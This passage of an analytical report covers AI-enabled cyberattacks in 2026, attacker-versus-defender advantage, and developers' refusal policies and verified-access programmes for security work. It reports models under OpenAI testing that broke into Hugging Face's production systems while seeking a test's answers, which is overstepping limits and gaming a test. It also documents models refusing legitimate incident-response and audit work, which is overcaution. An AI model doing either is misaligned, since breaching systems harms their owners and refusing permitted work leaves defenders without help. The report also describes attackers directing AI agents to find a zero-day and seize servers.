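Two closed models have now solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, one with similar ability will appear by about the middle of 2027.

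### Attacks in 2026

On 20 November, Amazon's threat researchers published the most detailed public account of a real attack by AI agents. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an attacker gave a team of agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to take control of the servers. The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. Amazon has moderate confidence that the attacker is linked to China, based on the language of the instructions, the time zone and the choice of targets.

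On one server, the agents found a zero-day in MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images, and took over the machine. They went from first mapping the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. On 23 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

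Most of the campaign failed. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database without success, and more than 30,000 password guesses did not get them into another server. The case is therefore consistent with the view that an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. It also shows that patching is not enough against an attacker who can find a zero-day, although the university could have blocked this attack by keeping the tool off the public internet.

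Amazon knows so much because the attacker left the agents' server open to the internet without a login, a basic misconfiguration. More careful attackers leave no such record, so the known cases may be a poor guide to how common these attacks are or how often they succeed.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) gives few details of two cases in which attackers reportedly used AI. The first is a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic said AI had conducted almost entirely. The second comes from reports in mid-August that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous systems against several government organisations in one Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments and argues for more spending on them.

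On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

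The rise began soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which fits the view that open-weight models are helping attackers. But some of the attackers were using resold access to models that their makers control, and a rise in attempts does not show that more break-ins succeeded. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

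In July, models that OpenAI was testing reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In a statement quoted by Nanos and colleagues, OpenAI said the models had been looking for the answers to a test, so the incident is evidence of what models can do, not of how criminals were using them.

### Whether attackers gain first

People who expect attackers to benefit first mainly cite how long repairs take. An attacker can use a new model the day it appears, while a defender has to find the flaw, fix it, test the fix and install it everywhere. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, on this point. A hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

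Finding a flaw early protects nobody until someone fixes it, and fixes came slowly in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Starting in April, its members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so defenders had a little over four months before an open-weight model could build complete attacks. By early November, outside maintainers had fixed only about 5% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly.

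In April, some people expected much worse than has happened so far. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, quotes this as an example of exaggeration in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert argued in early October that GLM-5.3 had reached the feared level of ability more than a month earlier and that little had visibly changed. In his view, even an accidental release of Mythos Preview would have sped up existing trends but not caused a sudden change.

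A series of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert also gave more credit to people who had predicted a long period of instability, and expected an expensive change in how the industry maintains software.

A month or two was too short to settle the question, because attackers need time to build tools around a new model and victims may not discover a break-in for months. The UK and US warnings came after Lambert's essay and count against the claim that little had changed, but they do not describe a disaster. Attackers had used very few of the AI-discovered flaws that VulnCheck counted. Switzerland's NCSC wrote in May, in *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026), that the scale of autonomous attacks was still unclear, although AI was making attackers'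 work much easier.

The long-run case for defenders is that repairs last. Once a software maker fixes a flaw and users install the update, no attacker can use that flaw against them, however good the attacker's model is. Makers can also search their code before release, when attackers cannot see it. According to Nanos and colleagues, Google says it has fully automated finding and fixing bugs in Chrome, and one of the bugs its team described had been there for 13 years. Chrome and Firefox now ship updates every week.

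Open-weight models can also help defenders who would otherwise have no strong model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response to the July incident. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's article that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt.

Both sides could be right about different periods, with attackers gaining for a year or two and defenders after that. The argument that defenders gain in the long run depends on old flaws being fixed faster than new ones are introduced. That looks plausible for Chrome, which has a large security team and updates itself. It is less likely for a hospital's old equipment or an open-source project maintained by one volunteer. Programmers who use AI may also be introducing new flaws, as Nanos and colleagues suggest for some of the tools that AI companies rely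 on.

Ament and colleagues do not claim that the ability helps attackers or defenders more overall, and their results show why this is hard to judge. The same open-weight model succeeded against every Firefox version they tried but failed against Chrome, so the outcome may depend more on the defender than on the model.

Unlike most software users, cloud tenants can correct their own misconfigurations without waiting for a vendor to release a fix. The online shop could close its invoice folder within a minute of learning that it was public. But a tenant's settings change every week, and each change can expose something that was closed at the last audit. If the shop audits itself once a year, an attacker's agent may be the first to check most of those changes.

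## Refusals and restricted access for security work

An employee of the online shop might ask a model to search the shop's source code for weaknesses and show that an outsider could exploit one. An intruder with a stolen copy of the code could send an identical request. The model has no way to confirm whether the sender has the owner's permission.

A model that helps everyone with security work will help some attackers, but refusing everyone may stop a company's audit just when someone needs to show that a weakness is real.

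### Refusing by topic

The simplest policy is to block a whole subject. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described its public model Fable 5 as blocking "dual-use" cyber work, which could serve attackers or defenders. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Reuters, in remarks quoted by teiss, that if a student asks Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in a program, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

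The block is not due to a lack of skill. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest public model, Fable 5.2, as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use.

A rule that refuses requests by topic stops many defenders, though it is easy to state. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work".

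Restrictions affect some steps of an audit more than others. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, users need no special access to review code, fix known problems or triage alerts, but they may need it to validate exploits or run penetration tests. A company without special access could therefore still have a model read its configuration files, but it would have more trouble getting a proof-of-concept exploit.

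### Judging what a request would do

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging each request by its technical content. They gave three frontier models two requests that asked for the same actions but had different introductions. All three models refused one and carried out the other. The framework therefore rates each request on five scales, regardless of the user's stated purpose.

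The table shows how security experts rated a request to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy them and delete the activity logs.

| Scale | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | The likely harm if the user is hostile | Medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer would supply | One to three years' experience |
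| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask for this | Low |

The developer then decides which combinations to allow. The strictest policy in the paper allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse the storage request but should allow a request to review IAM rules and remove unnecessary permissions.

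A small addition to a request can change its rating. Scanning source code for common weaknesses contributes minimally to an attack, but the contribution becomes meaningful if the user also asks for an exploit. If the model must then find targets and run the exploit against them, it does all or nearly all of the work.

The framework is not yet a working filter, because experts assigned its ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings "highly subjective" and recommend basing them on data. They also want developers to add controls that consider a user's overall activity, because the framework rates each request in isolation.

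Even perfect ratings would not distinguish the shop's employee from the intruder, because identical requests get identical ratings. If 10,000 people ask for the same demonstration and 100 of them are attackers, all 10,000 requests get the same rating.

| Policy | Defenders helped | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 9,900 | 100 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Help verified users, if the checks admit 80% of defenders and 2% of attackers | 7,920 | 2 |

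Under a rule based only on content, the only options are those in the first two rows. Refusing everyone could still be reasonable for the most dangerous requests, since a small share of attacks causes most of the harm.

### Checking who is asking

Anthropic revised its verification programme on 6 October 2026. The programme now has three tiers, and each reduces the safeguards on recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models by a different amount.

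| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

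Individuals prove their identity with a government-issued document. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show an accreditation or a recent credit on a CVE entry. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. These rules favour established firms, and an independent researcher cannot get Red Team Access.

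An in-house red team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Anthropic verifies the testers but largely takes their word that they have permission for each test. It bans some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. The shop could not use the programme to test its own website this way.

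OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two main tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for tasks such as exploit validation. In August, OpenAI published the share of advanced security requests that its models completed in an internal test.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
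| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removes the filters around the model but leaves the model's own trained refusals. The test consists of unusually risky requests, so its results are weak evidence about routine work such as reading logs. It also measures only whether the model is willing to answer, and the answers may still be wrong.

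OpenAI's latest access table changes the rules for newer models. Blue reduces refusals for GPT-6 Sol but not for GPT-6.2 Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, needs a separate approval. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. That could help prevent the problem seen in AISI's tests, where agents strayed outside their targets, but someone still has to set the scope honestly.

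Models can still refuse security requests from approved users. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page from June, says that some safeguards still apply to verified users, and Anthropic gives the same warning. OpenAI lets customers test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. A security firm in Anthropic's programme needs further approval before it can use its access for client work.

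Verification also reduces participants' privacy somewhat. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, and the default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans a system that would keep the data in the customer's own cloud storage.

### Reserving the strongest models

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview more tightly in April. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could begin fixing important software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Developers can no longer assume that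 only skilled users are dangerous when a model supplies that much expertise.

Project Glasswing selects its participants, which leaves most defenders out. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the program added about 150 organisations in June, bringing the total to roughly 200. An ordinary online shop would have had little chance of joining. At about that time, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

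Since August, Anthropic has also offered a compromise in which customers receive the model's findings but cannot give it instructions. Its Claude Security product runs Mythos on a customer's source code and returns a list of weaknesses with suggested fixes. Anthropic argues this is much safer than direct access because a user cannot steer the model towards building an attack. But the product only scans code, so the shop would need something else to probe its live cloud.

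OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups including local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The subsidy lowers the cost of access, but a small organisation still needs staff who can check the model's findings and fix the flaws.

### Two complaints from practice

Nanos and colleagues ran into refusals from language models while auditing GPU clouds for SemiAnalysis. They wanted demonstrations of known flaws to show the providers. Fable rejected even simple security questions and passed them to Opus 4.8, which also refused. GPT-5.6 Sol was more flexible and helped with planning, but eventually began to refuse too.

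Switching to open-weight models solved only part of the problem, and Nanos and colleagues compare the situation to "fighting with one hand tied behind your back". Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 often refused to build working demonstrations, even when the auditors limited the request to authorised testing. DeepSeek V4 refused less often but made more mistakes.

They do not count the refusals or estimate the time lost, and the audit still produced its demonstrations. They worked with the normal safeguards in force, and their account of the refusals doesn't mention applying for verified access. Their complaint is therefore good evidence of the refusals an unverified professional encounters, but weaker evidence about the verification programmes.

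The second complaint comes from Hugging Face, which was investigating the July break-in carried out by models that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that commercial models blocked the work. Its staff had to submit large numbers of real attack commands from a log of more than 17,000 events, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours, though they say it would usually take days.

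Hugging Face does not name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, as do Nanos and colleagues. Fortune (2026) also reported the refusals but relied on Hugging Face's post, so it does not independently confirm them. Hugging Face has a conflict of interest, which Nanos and colleagues mention in passing, because it hosts open-weight models and benefits when people use them. However, the company writes that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

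These complaints call for different remedies. Hugging Face wanted an explanation of an attack that had already happened. Linder and colleagues rate a similar request, to look for intrusions in a network log, as having significant defensive benefit, so a policy based on the task might have allowed the work. SemiAnalysis wanted working attacks. An intruder would want the same thing, so the developer can't decide from the request alone and has to know something about the user.

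Under the current terms, Anthropic's Defense Access covers incident response, while exploit development requires Red Team Access. A company that applied for Defense Access after discovering a break-in could wait two days for access even if Anthropic met its target. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

### What restriction buys when open-weight models exist

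The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers could benefit first if AI developers released such models carelessly.

The time helps only if people use it to make repairs. By November, outside maintainers had made repairs for only about 5% of Anthropic's direct reports, which suggests that they needed more than early warning. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, experts also check the findings and develop patches. OpenAI reports 1,885 findings, 661 patches and 458 patches accepted by maintainers, or about one accepted patch for every four findings. The two companies count different things, but supplying a tested patch plausibly removes much of the work that delays maintainers.

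The other argument is that the developer keeps control over who uses the model. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI's terms allow it to suspend a customer without a refund. OpenAI acknowledges in its programme's application form that its checks will not prevent all misuse.

That control also makes hosted models less dependable for defenders. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time this year, and Anthropic then restored access for some US organisations. A defender outside the US might have lost access even if it had done nothing wrong.

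Restrictions are hardest to justify where open-weight models can already do the same work. Refusing to explain an attack log or check a known flaw probably hurts defenders more than attackers, who can use GLM-5.3 instead. There is a stronger case for restricting help with long attacks, where closed models still lead. Attackers use illegally resold access to closed models, which suggests they still find them useful. AISI estimates that open-weight models are only 4 to 7 months behind, so a restriction that makes sense now may achieve little within months, and developers should review each one as open-weight models improve.

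Defenders can also turn to open-weight models when other models refuse to help. This worked for Hugging Face, and it kept the stolen credentials in the logs off another company's computers. But few small companies have the hardware or staff to set up a large model during a break-in.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. The online shop could rent suitable hardware and rehearse with the logs from its last audit. The rehearsal should include the requests the shop would make in a real investigation, because open-weight models refuse some security work too.
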